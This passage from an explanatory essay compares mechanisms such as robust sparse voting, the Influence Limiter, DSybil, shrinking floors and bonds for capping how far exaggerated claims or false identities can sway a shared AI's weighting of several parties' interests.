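Another approach limits the effect of a claim instead of its size. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) introduces a way to combine scores so that no voter can move a result by more than a chosen amount L, however extreme their score. Each score pulls the result towards itself with the same force, however far away it is, while a pull back towards zero gets stronger as the result moves away from zero. With L set to 5, one voter who reports 100 moves the result from 0 to 5, and three such voters move it to 15. An ordinary average has no such limit, and neither does a median when few people vote.

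The method works best in large groups. If honest scores lie between −1 and 1, a refined version gives exactly the average of those scores when there are at least 8 ÷ L voters. With five parties, L must be at least 1.6, so one party could move the result by four fifths of the scale. F dishonest voters can move the result by up to F × L, so a party that splits into several identities can move it by up to L for each one.

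### The Influence Limiter

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami) describes a cap on influence that depends on each participant's record and takes false identities into account. It is designed for websites that use other people's ratings to predict what a user will like, where a film company might create many accounts to promote a bad film.

The Influence Limiter processes a film's ratings one at a time and records how far each one moves its prediction of a user's rating. When the user later rates the film, the algorithm calculates how much each earlier rating helped or harmed the prediction and adds the result to that rater's record. For the next film, it scales down the rater's influence until the worst harm the new rating could do is no greater than the rater's net past help plus c/n, where n is the number of false identities the system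 should withstand and c is the total damage its designers will accept.

If c is 1 and n is 100, a newcomer can do at most 0.01 of harm. If a bad rating with full influence could do 0.5 of harm, the algorithm gives the newcomer's first rating 2% of its normal effect. A helpful rating increases this allowance for harm, which lets the next rating have more effect, while a harmful rating uses it up. No identity can do more than 0.01 of net harm, so a hundred of them can do at most 1. Resnick and Sami also argue that a rater who wants as much influence as possible should rate honestly.

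The limit also makes the system ignore part of what honest newcomers know. Resnick and Sami prove that the information it discards from each honest rater is at most of order log(n/c). The bound is logarithmic because a rater's allowance can grow exponentially with a good record. If each helpful rating doubled the allowance, protecting against a hundred times as many false identities would require every honest rater to make about seven more ratings at reduced influence.

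They also prove that no other system can avoid this loss. An attacker can create accounts that rate at random, and some of these will look well informed for a while. Until enough ratings have come in, nobody can reliably tell a lucky guesser from a real expert, so any system that restrains lucky guessers must also restrain experts. The more guessers there may be, the longer it takes to tell them apart. A system that withstood an unlimited number of these accounts would have to discard everything honest raters know.

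*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, partly gets around this result. Its system withstands any number of false identities over time, but the number of bad recommendations grows with the logarithm of how many false identities vote on a single item. The system relies on a few very active honest users usually voting on most of the good items, and it stops giving anyone more trust once a user has enough help. In tests on a year of data from Digg, a news-sharing site, about 12% of recommendations were bad when each item had up to 10 billion false votes and an average of 1,239 honest ones.

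Even when identities are verified, honest users suffer losses while learning whom to trust. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) studies users with verified identities who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. Over each user's first k dealings, Christiano's protocol limits the loss from each dishonest user to the order of k^(2/3). He also proves that honest users must together lose at least the order of √k per dishonest user to gather enough evidence to identify that user.

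The Influence Limiter starts everyone near zero influence instead of guaranteeing them a minimum. With a floor of 0.05, ten false identities have a guaranteed combined weight of 0.5, but under the limiter even a hundred can do no more than c of damage between them. However, a founder whose mistakes had used up its allowance would have almost no influence left to earn it back with. The limiter would therefore be better suited to setting how much weight the AI gives a party's predictions than how much it gives the party's interests. It also measures only a rating's immediate effect, so a claim that misleads later forecasters can go unpunished, and it can't be used to score a warning about a plan that the AI then drops.

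### When one party is right and the rest are wrong

A cap does the most harm when one party sees something that everyone else has missed. Suppose Bob has a weight of 0.1 and gives a disaster a 50% chance, while the others give it 1%. If it happens, the bare rule raises his weight to 0.847. With a growth cap of 1.5, it rises only to 0.15, with a cap of 1.1 to 0.11, and under WSU with η at 0.5 to 0.133. Under any of these limits, the others can still overrule him if a second disaster of the same kind is coming.

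The parties can't simply lift the cap for surprising successes, because reckless parties aim for those. Suppose Bob falsely claims certainty in each of fifty rounds, each time about a different event that has a 1% chance of happening. He has about a 40% chance of being right at least once, and a clipped floor cancels his losses along the way. A growth cap crudely compensates for those cancelled losses. The parties need it much less under a ring-fenced floor, which doesn't cancel them.

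### Floors that shrink and recover

The parties could also let the guarantee shrink after failures and recover with time. Suppose a clipped floor of 0.1 halves when a claim of certainty fails. If Bob claims to be certain that an event with a 10% chance will happen, his expected weight is 0.098, slightly less than if he were honest. But if the event has a 24% chance, the same claim still gives him 0.114. To remove the temptation to exaggerate for every event, the parties would have to cut the floor to 0.01 after one failure, which takes away as much of his influence as the bond of 0.09 calculated earlier.

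The penalty is weaker if the floor recovers gradually. Suppose Bob would keep whatever he won for ten rounds, and the penalty cuts his floor from 0.1 to 0.01. If the floor then climbs back to 0.1 in equal steps, he loses only half of the 0.09 on average, so the climb would have to take about twenty rounds to deter him as much as a ten-round cut to 0.01.

Deciding which failures should count is hard. If the floor halves whenever an event that Bob called 90% likely fails to happen, he loses half his floor on one such claim in ten, on average, even if his forecasts are perfectly accurate. To offset this, each success would have to raise the floor by about 8%. But a floor that rises after successes and falls after failures is a second weight, and it can collapse like the first.

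Letting the floor recover with time alone avoids that collapse. Suppose a party that behaves well has a floor of 0.1, and a reduced floor regains a tenth of its shortfall every round but halves after each failure. A party that fails every round then keeps a floor of about 0.009, which is all the agreement guarantees regardless of behavior.

That may be too little for a floor to serve its purposes. A party with a weight of 0.009 couldn't stop the plan worth 5 to Alice even if it were certain to lose 100, and its floor might be at its lowest just when such a plan came up. The parties could instead split the guarantee into a fixed 5%, which is just enough to stop that plan, and another 5% that shrinks after failures. They could also reduce the second part only for misconduct, such as hiding an identity, so that honest mistakes never reduced a party's protection.

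Johnson makes a similar distinction for AI agents. If an agent's errors look random, as they might after a software fault, the protocol puts it in quarantine. This reduces its voting weight but doesn't count towards a ban, and the agent can participate fully again once its operator has repaired it. If it still makes errors after the quarantine's time limit, it faces the usual penalties. Those penalties were never applied in Johnson's simulations, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

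### Which limits need bonds or identity checks?

Ring-fencing removes the free option without a bond. Growth caps and trimming don't, and a growth cap doesn't reduce the bond of 0.09 that a floor of 0.1 requires. Nearly certain events determine the size of that bond, and a correct claim about such an event raises a weight too little to reach the cap. Partial stakes do reduce the bond. If each party stakes half its weight, every gain from false certainty halves, and the bond falls to 0.045.

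Whether a cap needs identity checks depends on how the agreement defines the cap. A limit of 1.5 times a party's weight allows the same total growth if the party divides that weight between two identities. Splitting doesn't weaken a ceiling on claimed harm either, because two identities with weights of 0.05 that each claim a loss of 40 have the same effect as one identity with a weight of 0.1 that claims the same loss. But a fixed allowance for each identity, such as five severe claims per hundred plans, doubles when a party splits in two. The Influence Limiter needs a rough upper limit on the number of false identities. None of these caps stops a party from collecting another guaranteed minimum for each extra identity.

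A cap doesn't need identity checks if it depends on something that costs money. *Anduin* (2026) describes a reputation system for a marketplace of AI agents in which a dishonest seller can create any number of false buyers to praise its service. The weight of their praise can't exceed what those buyers have spent with sellers it doesn't control. The limit is $1,000 whether the seller spends $1,000 through one false buyer or $10 through each of a hundred. A shared AI could tie extra influence to spending in the same way, but tying the guaranteed minimum to spending would fail the parties that can't afford to pay.
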